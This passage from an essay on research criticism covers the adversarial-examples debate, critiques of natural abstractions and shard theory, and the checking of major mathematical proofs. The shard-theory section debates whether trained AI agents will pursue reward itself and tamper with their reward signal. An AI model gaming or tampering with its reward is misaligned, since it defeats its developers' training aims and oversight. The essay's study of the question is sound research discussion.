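In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) set out to make adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. The standard method changes a photograph in whatever way moves the classifier towards the wrong answer. Getting a classifier to label a dog as a "plane" this way might make the photograph slightly bluer, which is a real clue because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran trained ten more classifiers and altered each photograph so that the original classifier gave the wrong answer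 while the other ten still gave the right one. A real clue should influence all of them, so this method avoids adding one.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of altered photograph. These are the results when the attacker could change each pixel only by a small amount:

| Measure | Standard method | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fool the original classifier | 99.6% | 98.6% |
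| Attacks that also fool a newly trained classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Correct answers on ordinary photographs after training on the altered ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Answers that name the next class on the list instead | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's adversarial photographs fooled the classifier they targeted and almost no other. A classifier trained on them, with cats labelled as deer, learned what a person would have learned from those labels and classified most unaltered photographs of cats as deer.

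Nakkiran also built a dataset with no faint patterns. Each image was all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule can tell such images apart even after an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But a large network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels was fooled by changes of 0.01.

The MIT team accepted both results. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had not meant to make, and thanked Nakkiran for pointing out that this might be a natural misunderstanding. The paper's title made that misunderstanding likely. They kept their main claim that fixing bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples as long as some of them come from useful patterns. They also said Nakkiran's result supported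 their view, because the photographs that failed to fool other classifiers were the ones that taught a new classifier nothing useful.

A weaker argument in their reply is that classifiers trained on their fixed-rule photographs relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible ones. Nakkiran's replication supports this when the attacker's total change to a photograph is limited, with 33.2% correct answers against 27.3% for the next class. When the change to each pixel is limited instead, the classifiers relied more on the visible patterns, by 40.4% to 23.7%.

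### Goh's two comments

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested another explanation. Step 3 might add traces of the new class's visible features as well as its faint ones, and a classifier could learn from those traces. Goh took ten features that provably withstand small changes and used only those to train a simple classifier on the altered photographs. Trained on the random version, it got 23.5% of ordinary photographs right, well above guessing, so some visible information had leaked in. Trained on the fixed-rule version, it got 6.8%, worse than guessing. Goh therefore advised caution about the random version but thought it plausible that faint patterns explained most of the fixed-rule result. The MIT team called the concern valid and said it was one of the main reasons they had designed the fixed-rule version.

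Goh's article seems to contain a mistake. It compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the MIT paper gives 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for a different set of photographs. Using the wrong total makes the leak look less important. The conclusion still holds, but the 88% figure stayed in the article even though the other participants could comment before publication.

A separate comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), identified a flaw in the paper's definition of these features. Suppose one feature is +1 for planes and −1 for frogs and hardly changes under attack. Another is unrelated to the class, averages zero, and can move by 5 after an invisible change. Their sum still tends to point to the right class, but an attacker can reverse it. Under this definition, the sum is a useful, non-robust feature, although everything useful in it comes from the robust feature.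 Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous because every dataset would have non-robust features under it.

The MIT team agreed with Goh that their theory allowed such mixtures. But they argued that the fixed-rule experiment ruled out the mixtures as an explanation, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the new classifier would then learn the wrong label for the useful part.

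The revised paper includes a remark about the mixtures, a note on Goh's leak and a footnote saying that some adversarial examples, such as Nakkiran's, may have other causes. But its introduction still calls vulnerability to adversarial examples "a direct result" of sensitivity to useful features. Someone who reads only the title and introduction could easily form the misunderstanding that Nakkiran identified.

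### Wallace's unaltered photographs

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that the alterations were unnecessary. Wallace briefly trained a classifier to 63.1% accuracy on the test photographs and used it to label the 50,000 training photographs. A new classifier, trained only on the 18,768 photographs that the first had labelled wrongly, with those wrong labels, got 49.7% of ordinary photographs right.

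Wallace concluded that the wrong labels contain information about the classifier that produced them, which lets a second classifier partly copy the first. In another test, a classifier for handwritten digits labeled pictures of clothes, so a dress might get the label "8". A new classifier trained only on those pictures and labels classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly.

The MIT team welcomed the experiments but denied that Wallace's conclusion counted against their own. They argued that if a classifier wrongly calls a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green, a new classifier trained on that label learns that green suggests a frog, which is a useful feature. They also pointed to Nakkiran's altered photographs, whose labels also came from a classifier's answers but did not let a new classifier copy it. Because Distill had collected the comments together, the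 team could use one critic's experiment to test another's explanation. Distill published no further reply from Wallace.

### The scientific question in 2025 and 2026

Later work supports both the MIT team and Nakkiran. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues describe the theory of non-robust features as widely accepted but incomplete. They repeated the MIT experiment and got 62.0% with random classes and 33.4% with the fixed rule. With Nakkiran's method, the scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%.

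Crawford and colleagues then estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is by checking whether other classifiers, trained in the same way, also changed their answers. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, the other classifiers barely reacted to 64% of the successful attacks. At 8/255, this was true of only 0.2%. Weak attacks therefore seem to often exploit quirks of a single classifier, while stronger ones mostly use patterns that all the classifiers have learned. A training method that makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its settings protected it against attacks on its quirks but did not make the learned patterns more robust.

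Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether non-robust features are useful. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), work from 2023 found that they help only models trained on labelled examples. *Natural Jammers* itself argues that non-robust features can mislead classifiers even on unaltered photographs. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the basic mechanism. They suggest that a major cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes adversarial examples to classifiers accepting a vastly wider variety of images as a cat, for example, than a person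 would.

### Who the critics were

Most of the commentators were already specialists. Justin Gilmer of Google Brain had co-written a rival explanation of adversarial examples based on geometry. Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, had co-written a test of how well classifiers work on damaged images. In a joint comment, they urged researchers to study more kinds of robustness, and the MIT team agreed. Goh worked at OpenAI and had written Distill's article on momentum. Nakkiran was at OpenAI and Harvard, and Wallace was at the Allen Institute for AI. The discussion shows that existing critics can produce deeper criticism, but it gives little evidence that the number of critics grew.

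The exception may be Reiichiro Nakano, who listed no institution. *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* (Nakano, 2019) started from a graph in the MIT paper which suggested that one type of network was worse than others at learning non-robust features. That type was also known to be unusually good at style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. Nakano tried a robust network that the MIT team had released and found it much better at style transfer than an ordinary one. The clear graph and free download may therefore have helped someone outside the usual institutions contribute, though Nakano extended the MIT paper's claim and did not look for faults in it.

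### What made the criticism possible

The paper's precision helped its critics most directly. The MIT team had described an experiment in steps and predicted its result, so Nakkiran could change one step and see whether the result disappeared. Nobody can do this with a conceptual argument about how future AI systems will behave. Critics also objected to less precise parts of the paper, its title and its definition of a feature, but some of these objections were about what the team had meant. Nakkiran's article relies on a statement of the two competing views that the team had supplied privately, so even specialists needed some explanation that this prominent paper did not contain.

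The editors said that releasing the code, models and data had made replication much easier. But Goh and Nakkiran rebuilt the wrong-label experiment themselves, so a good description may have been enough to replicate it.

The effect of the paper's fame is harder to separate from that of the credit Distill offered. The editors later cited both, remarking that reviewers work far harder when a paper matters to the community and their comments count as research. Some commentators had begun their work before Distill approached them, so credit can't explain why they started, though it may have encouraged them to finish and publish. Nakkiran thanked Olah and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever for motivating the work, which suggests that encouragement from an editor also helped.

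The paper also went through ordinary conference review. The published meta-review from NeurIPS (2019) is three sentences long. In it, the meta-reviewer praises the paper, says the reviewers agreed early on its merits, and asks the authors to make the changes they had promised, without naming any fault. The reviewers' own reports may have gone much further, but a meta-review gives readers nothing to test or cite. Nakkiran's comment, by contrast, gave Crawford and colleagues a method they could still use seven years later.

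To test whether credit or the paper's fame motivated critics more, Distill's editors could have offered the same terms to critics of an obscure paper. If specialists had still spent weeks critiquing it, credit would seem the stronger motive.

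## Distillations that also criticised: natural abstractions and shard theory

The critics in Distill's debate worked from a paper that described its experiments step by step. Many alignment arguments are instead spread over a series of informal posts, so a critic first has to work out what the author is claiming. Alignment researchers did this for two research programmes that were not their own, John Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions and shard theory. In each case, they published a distillation and their objections in the same post.

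### Wentworth's hypothesis

An abstraction is a summary that throws away most of the detail about something and keeps what is useful for prediction. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading, but not how each of its hairs is moving. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world can be summarised in this way, and that very different minds will settle on roughly the same summaries.

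If he is right, an AI system will probably have concepts people can recognise, such as "tree", and perhaps even something close to human values. Researchers could then look for the right concept inside the system and direct the system towards it. If he is wrong, they may have to work much harder to get AI systems to use human concepts at all.

Wentworth also proposed a mathematical account of which summaries are natural, based on redundant information, which many parts of a system carry at once. You can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, using the average speed of the atoms there and their distance from the axle, but you couldn't work out the exact speed of one atom from a patch on the other side. The gear's rotation, unlike the motion of a single atom, is therefore a candidate for a natural abstraction.

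### Nine claims instead of one

Wentworth developed these ideas over several years in a large number of posts, many of which added one small piece. He stated most of the definitions and proofs informally, so a careless reader could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem. Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, explained the whole programme in one long post. They split the hypothesis into nine claims, which let them discuss the support for each one separately:

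| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The universe allows good summaries at all | Some version of this is uncontroversial |
| Most minds draw on the same small pool of abstractions | No theorem |
| The abstractions in the pool are roughly discrete | No theorem |
| General-purpose minds can learn any of them | No theorem |
| Humans and machine-learning models both use them | No theorem, and mixed evidence from neural networks |
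| Natural abstractions depend on redundant information | Some, because two other plausible definitions lead to the same place |
| Wentworth's mathematical definitions capture redundancy | Informal arguments, and Wentworth was less sure of this than of most of the others |
| Most information is not redundant | Intuition and examples, but no theorem |
| This is because influences are local and noise and chaos wash out detail | An informal argument |

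The claim about discreteness shows why the split is useful. A gear's rotation speed and its temperature are both redundant, but so is twice the speed plus half the temperature. If minds could use any such mixture, two of them might share all their information and still have no concepts in common. Jenner and colleagues noticed that people rarely mentioned this claim, and that Wentworth's mathematics defined only all the redundant information taken together, without dividing it into separate concepts.

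Listing claims separately also discourages people from accepting or rejecting a programme as a whole. Someone who is 90% confident in each of nine unrelated claims should be only 39% confident that all nine are true. The figure would probably be higher for Wentworth's claims, which are related, but a reader who never separates them is unlikely to calculate it.

### Writing out the proofs

Chan wrote a formal proof of Wentworth's "telephone theorem", which resembles the game where players whisper a message along a line. If each variable in a chain depends only on the one before it, the amount that the *n*th variable reveals about the start of the chain can't increase as *n* grows. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Far enough along, whatever information remains passes on nearly intact. Wentworth concluded that information is either perfectly conserved or completely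 lost in the long run. Jenner and colleagues thought the theorem was much narrower than his description of it.

Lang proved a second theorem, about systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a small summary captures everything such a system reveals about some unknown quantities, then most of the system's variables must follow a type of probability distribution that is easy to work with.

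The three also met Wentworth to check their understanding, and showed him a draft. He told them that his proof of a link between the second theorem and redundant information had turned out to be wrong, and that he thought the whole statement was 80% likely to be false. He had been hopeful about that proof in an update the year before. He also told them that a theorem in another post had an incorrect proof sketch and might be false. Wentworth had admitted these faults himself, but the distillation reported them publicly, where people who had read only his earlier posts could learn of them.

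In one of those posts, Wentworth said he would ignore some subtleties and hope that a mathematician would clean them up. Jenner and colleagues were the first to formalise the two theorems fully, about a year and a half after he published them. They didn't object to dividing the work this way, but concluded that researchers shouldn't count on others to formalise, explain or test their ideas unless someone makes sure it happens.

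### Two particles and a choice of variables

One of Wentworth's definitions of redundant information uses resampling. You pick one of the variables that describe a system and replace its value with a new one drawn at random, given the values of all the others. After you repeat this many times with different variables, anything you can still recover about the original values must have been present in more than one variable.

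Jenner and colleagues objected that the answer depends on which variables you list. They gave the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a point. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which all four arrangements are equally likely:

| First particle | Second particle | Centre | Separation (second minus first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| 11 | 9 | 10 | −2 |
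| −11 | −9 | −10 | 2 |
| −9 | −11 | −10 | −2 |

Suppose the variables are the two positions. If the second particle is at 11, the first must be at 9, so drawing its position again changes nothing. Resampling therefore preserves all the information, so there are two bits of redundant information.

We can also describe the same particles by their centre and separation. If the separation is 2, the centre is equally likely to be at 10 or −10, so redrawing the centre is a coin toss, and so is redrawing the separation. Redrawing both removes all information about the original arrangement. The redundant information therefore drops from two bits to zero, although the particles are the same and physicists often use both descriptions. Wentworth's other definitions also depend on the choice of variables.

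Wentworth disputed this criticism, replying that physical influences are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, and that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of distant regions. His rule would exclude the centre if the two particles were far apart. He suggested resampling several variables at once to deal with different descriptions of a single region.

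One of the three critics answered that describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems perfectly reasonable. The critic added that many small changes of description, each confined to one neighbourhood, can add up to a change involving many variables if the neighbourhoods overlap. The exchange did not settle the question. But the three were capable critics in the full sense, because they had checked their account of the claim with its author, identified a specific weakness and defended their objection against his reply.

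### What Wentworth conceded

Wentworth accepted several other criticisms almost entirely. One was that his theorems described infinite limits, whereas useful abstractions apply over finite distances. A gear's rotation matters to somebody standing a few feet away, but noise would wash out that information before it reached another galaxy. The telephone theorem covers only the infinite case.

Wentworth also agreed that his results ignored how minds represent information. If you scramble a message with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, the scrambled version contains all the original information, but nobody can use it. So two minds could share an abstraction by Wentworth's definitions and still be unable to translate it. This is a serious gap, because the hope for alignment was that people could recognise an AI system's concepts.

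Wentworth said he had already been working on both problems, so he probably learned little from the criticism, though it was much more informative for his readers. He had once written that it was "basically proven" that distant information has a low-dimensional summary, while noting that the theorems did not yet address the summary's dimension. Jenner and colleagues replied that the claim was about exactly that dimension. Wentworth admitted that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much. This counts as a changed claim, but he made the change in a comment under somebody else's post, where readers of the original could easily miss it.

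The critics also found it worrying that Wentworth called the hypothesis mainly empirical but had run no major experiments almost two years after announcing a project to test it. He replied that he had done some simple checks on small image-recognition networks the previous summer. He said he ran experiments when they helped him find the right answer, not to produce impressive proof for others.

### Aiming at truth before defensibility

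Wentworth gave a similar answer to the complaint that his work was imprecise. He argued that academic incentives push researchers to make their work more defensible than is best for finding the truth, and that they may add formal details just to complete a proof, even when those details match reality badly. He preferred to sketch an argument at the level of precision he trusted and formalise it once he knew the right way to do so. Until then, he wanted to explain what he thought he understood so that others could help, but he did not think it important to make mistakes easy to find where he already doubted the formal details.

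Leaving claims informal is reasonable in early research, but it makes criticism much harder. As Jenner and colleagues pointed out, if an informal claim has five possible readings, a critic has to refute all five, whereas a single counterexample can refute a formal claim. Frankenhuis and colleagues made a similar complaint about ambiguous theories in the social sciences. Wentworth was open about his doubts when asked, but readers often could not tell from his posts which parts he trusted.

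The critic who replied to Wentworth was sympathetic, having put things into past papers only to make them defensible, and agreed that formalising the wrong idea wastes effort. But the critic thought that more precision would get Wentworth to true and useful results faster, and warned that people can think about important problems for years without producing anything others can use. The critic also guessed that Wentworth's style of argument suited very few readers in the long run.

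Readers want different compromises between precision and readability, which the critic saw as a good argument for having separate distillers. Even a well-written piece might benefit from a second version by someone who thinks differently, for readers who share that way of thinking. This is a better reason for distillation than the idea that researchers write badly. It also suggests giving the same argument in two styles to mathematicians and engineers to see whether each group finds different faults.

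Much of the disagreement between Wentworth and his critics would disappear if authors labelled each claim as a theorem, a sketch or a guess. Labelling takes little time and doesn't commit authors to the wrong formal details. Jenner and colleagues had to label Wentworth's claims themselves, and for some claims they had to ask him.

### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work is about "natural latents". A natural latent is a variable that meets two conditions, at least approximately. Once you know it, observing one part of a system gives you no further information about the other parts, and you can estimate it from different parts. The temperature of a gas is a simple example, since any reasonably large portion of the gas gives a good estimate.

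The researchers working on natural latents have tried to state their results with a margin of error, as a theory of finite systems must, but this is still difficult. A reader objected that you can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. The researchers agreed that it is too strict to require that you can recover the latent from every part, and too lax to allow for the loss of only one part, since you could remove far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. They hoped for a theorem about latents that you can recover from most random samples of, say, 2% of the parts, with an error that shrinks as the percentage does. The obvious version fails because somebody could encode information so that you can recover it from any 2% of the parts but learn nothing about it from any single part.

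The problem of representation also seems to remain. The researchers treat two latents as the same if they carry the same information, so a usable message and its scrambled version would count as the same latent. They plan to build more expressive structures out of natural latents, which might help translate between quite different minds.

By November 2024, Wentworth was openly stating the claim about discreteness, which Jenner and colleagues had said people seldom mentioned. He described a "specific, discrete set of abstractions" in any environment and said that the hypothesis made non-trivial predictions about weaker agents because the set is discrete. Jenner and colleagues' list may have led him to emphasise the claim, or he may have done so anyway.

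One of the three co-authors later reviewed the post and stood by its criticisms, but was unsure that it had been particularly useful. The three had written it partly because newcomers seemed to overestimate Wentworth's progress. By the time of the review, people were discussing natural abstractions much less. The co-author suggested that this was because Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentored newcomers, and because other subjects had become more exciting. Some people might also have become pessimistic without saying so publicly. In hindsight, the co-author would have focused on a few key points instead of trying to be comprehensive.

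Dozens of later posts and comments link to the post, the latest from December 2025, and one reader returned to it "again and again" to explain the hypothesis to others. A reviewer who works on infra-Bayesianism also added a criticism, arguing that a claim about what all minds learn needs a theory of learning, which would show how much data and computation each abstraction requires. This is good evidence that a distillation can prompt new criticism, but the reviewer was already an expert in alignment theory.

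### Shard theory in nine theses

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started shard theory to explain how rewards during training shape an agent's values. They describe an agent as a collection of "shards", each influencing decisions in situations like those where it has led to reward before. A baby who has enjoyed juice develops a juice shard, which becomes active when juice might be available.

Lawrence Chan, who posts as LawrenceC, found the existing introductions to shard theory long-winded. In December 2022 he published an overview that stated the theory as nine theses and, separately, gave his opinion of each. Nate Soares later offered him a prize for it. Chan agreed that intelligent agents have internal models of the world. He was confused about whether an agent's values depend on the design of its neural network, and doubted that anyone could reliably shape those values in practice by choosing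 the rewards and the order of training. He also pointed out that the theory could still work for AI even if the ninth thesis, that it explains human values, were false.

Most of the long argument in the comments was about the fourth thesis, that it is a mistake to think of trained agents as maximising their reward. Chan objected that training selects for agents that get more reward. An agent might at first pursue something that correlates with reward, but as developers trained it on more kinds of task, fewer things would correlate perfectly with reward, so he expected training to favour agents that pursue the reward itself.

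One commenter replied that programmers don't want this to happen and will design the training to avoid it. People can also decide never to try cocaine because they know they might become addicted, and an AI system with enough foresight might avoid tampering with its reward for the same reason. Chan still thought tampering was quite likely by default, but agreed that it was far from inevitable.

Another participant argued that trained agents usually keep earning plenty of reward in new situations, so they may well keep maximising it, or something close to it, after training. A defender of the theory gave about a 2–5% chance that agents end up making decisions primarily on the basis of something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they care about reward at least somewhat. The participant then gave the example of an agent trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand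 end of a level. The agent may learn to go right rather than to want the coin, but it will still collect plenty of reward in similar levels. The participant added that agents definitely maximise reward in the situations they meet during training, and was no longer sure what he or she and the defender disagreed about.

The defender accepted that a trained agent would tend to earn more reward than a random one, but thought this predicted very little. The defender also rejected the claim about training, arguing that agents often fail to maximise reward even then. For example, a glitch in a computer game might give a million points to any player who performs 300 exact actions in a row. An agent will almost certainly never stumble on the sequence, so training can't reinforce it, and the agent will earn far less reward than it could have.

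Separate theses make this sort of exchange possible. The participants could argue about reward without first agreeing on what a shard is or whether the theory is true of babies. They moved from a general disagreement to narrower questions, such as whether agents maximise reward even during training, and the defender put probabilities on two predictions. The fourth thesis gave them one sentence to argue about, although none of them had to read a distillation for this argument, since several plainly knew the original posts.

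Readers also found faults in Chan's distillation, which contrasted shard theory with models of the mind as a group of "subagents". A commenter who had developed such a model pointed out that it already included two of the features Chan presented as distinctive of shard theory. Chan admitted that he should have read that work first.

### Two independent breakdowns

Another researcher, in the winter 2022 cohort of the training programme SERI MATS, broke shard theory into a list of separate claims without reading Chan's version, to produce an independent account. The researcher had noticed people asking whether they agreed with shard theory, and came to think this was the wrong question to ask about a collection of related claims. The list had ten main claims, six of which could mostly be stated without mentioning shards. The researcher agreed with two of the ten, tentatively agreed with two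 more and was undecided about six.

Both distillers separated the question of reward from the rest of shard theory, and both had trouble with its central concept, the shard. Chan found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying one in a given agent. The second distiller found the definition so broad for AI systems that it was hard to derive a falsifiable prediction from it.

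Comparing independent distillations can help show whether a distiller who gets stuck has found a flaw or just doesn't know enough. If two people get stuck at the same place without consulting each other, a flaw becomes more likely, although researchers with similar training may also lack the same knowledge.

### Whether later critics used a distillation

Soares published *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023) about two weeks after Jenner and colleagues' post, which he had not relied on. He had studied Wentworth's work the previous year and had questioned him throughout a shared journey that delays extended to about 36 hours. He considered their post better than his own but thought his draft added a few points.

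Soares himself distilled one of Wentworth's claims to test it. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because markets sometimes pass up a sure gain. Soares reduced this to a market of two people. An alien offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The alien then offers one in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1, and Bob refuses. Accepting both deals would have left each of them $2 better off. Soares replied that two sensible people would accept both and settle up between themselves, or sign a contract in advance.

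Soares had tried and failed several times to explain the objection in abstract terms. When he gave the example, Wentworth seemed to change his mind on the spot. The distillation helped Soares find the fault and helped Wentworth see it. Soares thought too few people in the field were doing this kind of work.

Soares reached the same conclusion as Jenner and colleagues about infinite limits. Wentworth had offered a theorem as an account of concepts like "window", but it worked only with infinitely many variables, and Soares protested, "There are only finitely many windows!" Wentworth later acknowledged that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases. Another reader, who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, had never felt misled about the state of the mathematics, but thought people who had read only the posts might have a different impression.

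*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), by a fellow in a programme on the theory of agents, started from a distillation. The fellow took a one-sentence definition from an earlier summary, which said that "a wide variety of cognitive systems" should converge on the same abstractions, and looked for systems that would not. In one example, two programs play a game on a grid of 36 squares. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the middle black and the rim white. Neither has enough memory to treat every square separately, so one will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the other "middle" and "rim".

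Wentworth replied that he did not expect such limited systems to converge. The hypothesis was about agents with fairly general abilities, and one of the clearest ways to refute it would be to show that such agents failed to converge when they had different goals. The fellow said this cleared up a lot. A commenter added that if both programs played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other would do.

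The fellow misunderstood the claim because the summary sentence left out the condition about general abilities. Jenner and colleagues had listed that condition separately, but the fellow, who cited their post in a comment, quoted only its headline version of the hypothesis. Even a careful distillation can therefore mislead someone who relies on its shortest sentence. The mistake was still useful, because it prompted Wentworth to state publicly what would count against his theory.

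### Insiders and outsiders

Nearly all of these critics already had connections to alignment research:

| Critic | Earlier training or connection | What the critic worked from |
|---|---|---|
| Jenner, Lang and Chan | Chan had co-written a study of whether networks learn the same representations, and Lang was in SERI MATS | Original posts and talks with Wentworth |
| Soares | Ran MIRI and had pursued a similar idea there | Original posts and talks with Wentworth |
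| Reviewer of the distillation | Worked on infra-Bayesianism | The distillation |
| Writer of *Abstractions are not Natural* | Fellow in a programme on the theory of agents | One sentence from a summary |
| Chan, on shard theory | Machine-learning research | Original posts and talks with Turner |

Some outsiders commented on Soares's review. An academic who worked in AI but was new to alignment was glad to see established researchers criticising one another, but raised no objection to the theory. Another reader argued that Wentworth needed to deal with Kant and Wittgenstein, and asked why people had voted the comment down. A third, who knew a little about the statistics of finite samples and had not read Wentworth's post, suggested that existing work might help to extend the theorem. This reader could make a technical suggestion because Soares had quoted the theorem and explained what was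 wrong with it, but the suggestion addressed how to repair the result and did not identify a new fault.

The clearest outside critic of shard theory was Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, who argued that genes influence many human values too strongly for the theory to be right. Chan's overview appeared later, so it can't have helped him, but its nine theses show where an objection like his applies. It challenges the ninth thesis, which is about people, but the claims about AI systems could still be true. A psychologist could test the ninth thesis without learning how to train a neural network.

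## Two mathematical proofs that were hard to check

Natural abstractions and shard theory are unfinished, so nobody can say how many faults their critics have missed. Mathematicians usually end up agreeing on whether a proof works, so proofs make it easier to see how a missing explanation affects the search for errors.

### Thurston and the theory of foliations

Olah and Carter cite *On proof and progress in mathematics*, by the geometer William Thurston. Thurston began his career by proving major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a closed book. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

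Thurston thought the field still had interesting questions, and he blamed its decline on his papers and on the way mathematicians give credit. His papers relied on background that people in a young field did not share, and they gave conclusions without the thinking behind them. He had assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand things for themselves and to have their own theorems to prove. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) reports that the 1976 paper that supposedly ended work in the field had actually called for more.

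This account is fairly believable because the author is describing his own mistake, but he could not separate the effect of hard papers from the effect of scarce credit. He mentions no false theorem of his that survived because people had stopped reading, but the field did lose people who could have extended his results.

Thurston took more trouble to explain his next subject, three-dimensional spaces. He wrote notes that tried to convey how he really thought, and sent them to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers found the notes inspiring, but typically reported that their seminar had needed three weeks to work out the details of one section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour to explain them to analysts. The reverse was true of other parts.

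Thurston thought mathematicians were poor at checking that a proof is formally correct but good at sensing where it might be weak. He wanted proofs to be as clear and simple as possible so that any weakness would be easy to detect. Olah and Carter's essay hardly mentions this benefit of clarity.

### Perelman's short papers

Thurston's work led him to the geometrization conjecture, roughly that every three-dimensional space of a certain kind breaks up into pieces with standard geometries. This conjecture implies the older Poincaré conjecture, a test for recognising the three-dimensional version of a sphere. Grigori Perelman claimed to prove both in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003.

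Kleiner and Lott (2006), in *Notes on Perelman's papers*, call his proofs "concise and, at times, sketchy". Three pairs of mathematicians wrote out the missing details:

| Authors | Exposition | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce Kleiner and John Lott | Notes posted online | First version June 2003, fuller version May 2006 |
| Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu | 366-page journal article | Submitted 2005, distributed June 2006 |
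| John Morgan and Gang Tian | A book | After May 2006 |

According to *Perelman, Poincare, and the Ricci Flow* (2008), Cao and Zhu's article was more than five times as long as Perelman's papers, which puts the originals at under 75 pages. The added length made the argument less dense.

Writing out the steps in full also helped the explainers check Perelman's proof. Kleiner and Lott found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments and marked them for the reader, but none of these invalidated the proof. Morgan and Tian's *Ricci Flow and the Poincare Conjecture* explains several points that Perelman had not directly addressed.

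The three checks were less independent than they look. Morgan and Tian referred to Kleiner and Lott's notes "countless times", and all four took part in a 2004 workshop on Perelman's second paper. Cao and Zhu replaced several of Perelman's arguments with their own, so at those points they checked the theorem but not his proof. *Structures of Three-Manifolds*, which favours Cao and Zhu, credits them with the first complete account and calls Kleiner and Lott's notes sketchy in several important places. Mathematicians could evidently get credit for explaining this proof, whereas Distill's editors struggled to secure it for explanations in general.

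### Mochizuki's long papers

The abc conjecture is about sums of whole numbers with no common factor, such as 3 + 125 = 128. The primes that divide these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, whose product is 30. The total, 128, is about 30 to the power 1.43. The conjecture is that for any fixed power above 1, only finitely many sums have a total larger than the product of their primes raised to that power.

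In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers, about 600 pages in all, that claimed to prove the conjecture. He called his method inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. The papers contained much new terminology and depended on a large body of his earlier work. Project LANA (2026), a group of mathematicians trying to settle the matter by computer, reports that mathematicians around Mochizuki wrote surveys and that there were workshops in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford from 2015. Many outside experts, the group says, still could not tell which steps they needed to check.

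Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) quotes two mathematicians on how the proof stood in December 2017. Brian Conrad knew of nobody outside Mochizuki's circle who would say, even off the record, that they were confident the proof was complete. Frank Calegari wrote that people were very reluctant to say there was a problem because they could not point to a definite error. So for more than five years the lack of a usable explanation held back specific criticism, although most experts declined to believe the claim.

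### The disputed step

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. In *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), they concluded that there was no proof. They thought it failed near the end of the argument for Corollary 3.12 in the third paper.

IUT connects two copies of ordinary arithmetic by matching only part of their structure. Project LANA gives a toy example using the whole numbers and the polynomials with coefficients modulo 3. Elements of both systems factor into primes, so pairing up the primes can make multiplication agree, though not addition. A calculation that needs only multiplication then carries over. Mochizuki claims that a calculation of certain sizes also carries over through a much more elaborate link, with only a small error.

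The dispute is about what this calculation gives. Call the quantity that the proof has to limit *h*, and the quantity that is supposed to limit it *D*. The proof also uses a prime number ℓ. Leaving out the error terms and taking ℓ = 5, which is far too small for the real proof, the corollary says that −*h* is at most the average of two terms:

| | First term | Second term | Average | What follows |
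|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mochizuki's version | *D* − *h* | 2*D* − 4*h* | 1.5*D* − 2.5*h* | *h* is at most *D* |
| Scholze and Stix's version | *D* − *h* | 2*D* − *h* | 1.5*D* − *h* | *D* is at least 0 |

The first version limits *h*, as the proof requires. The second says nothing about *h* at all. The only difference is the 4 in the second term. (In general, the term numbered *j* has a factor of *j*².)

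Scholze and Stix argued that the factor *j*² can't be there. The sizes belong to separate copies of the number line, and you have to match up the copies before you can compare the sizes. Putting in *j*² at one point makes the matches inconsistent, as if you could change dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars, and end up with four times as much money. Mochizuki answered on the last day that the matches do agree once you allow for certain kinds of looseness in the theory. Scholze and Stix thought the looseness would have to be so great that the inequality would be useless.

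To reach this point they had distilled the theory themselves, with what they called "radical simplifications". They replaced one of its central objects, the Hodge theater, with little more than a choice of curve. These simplifications made the theorem just before the corollary trivial. They reported that Mochizuki had accepted some of the simplifications but could not convince them that the others were wrong.

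### Mochizuki's reply and the journal's decision

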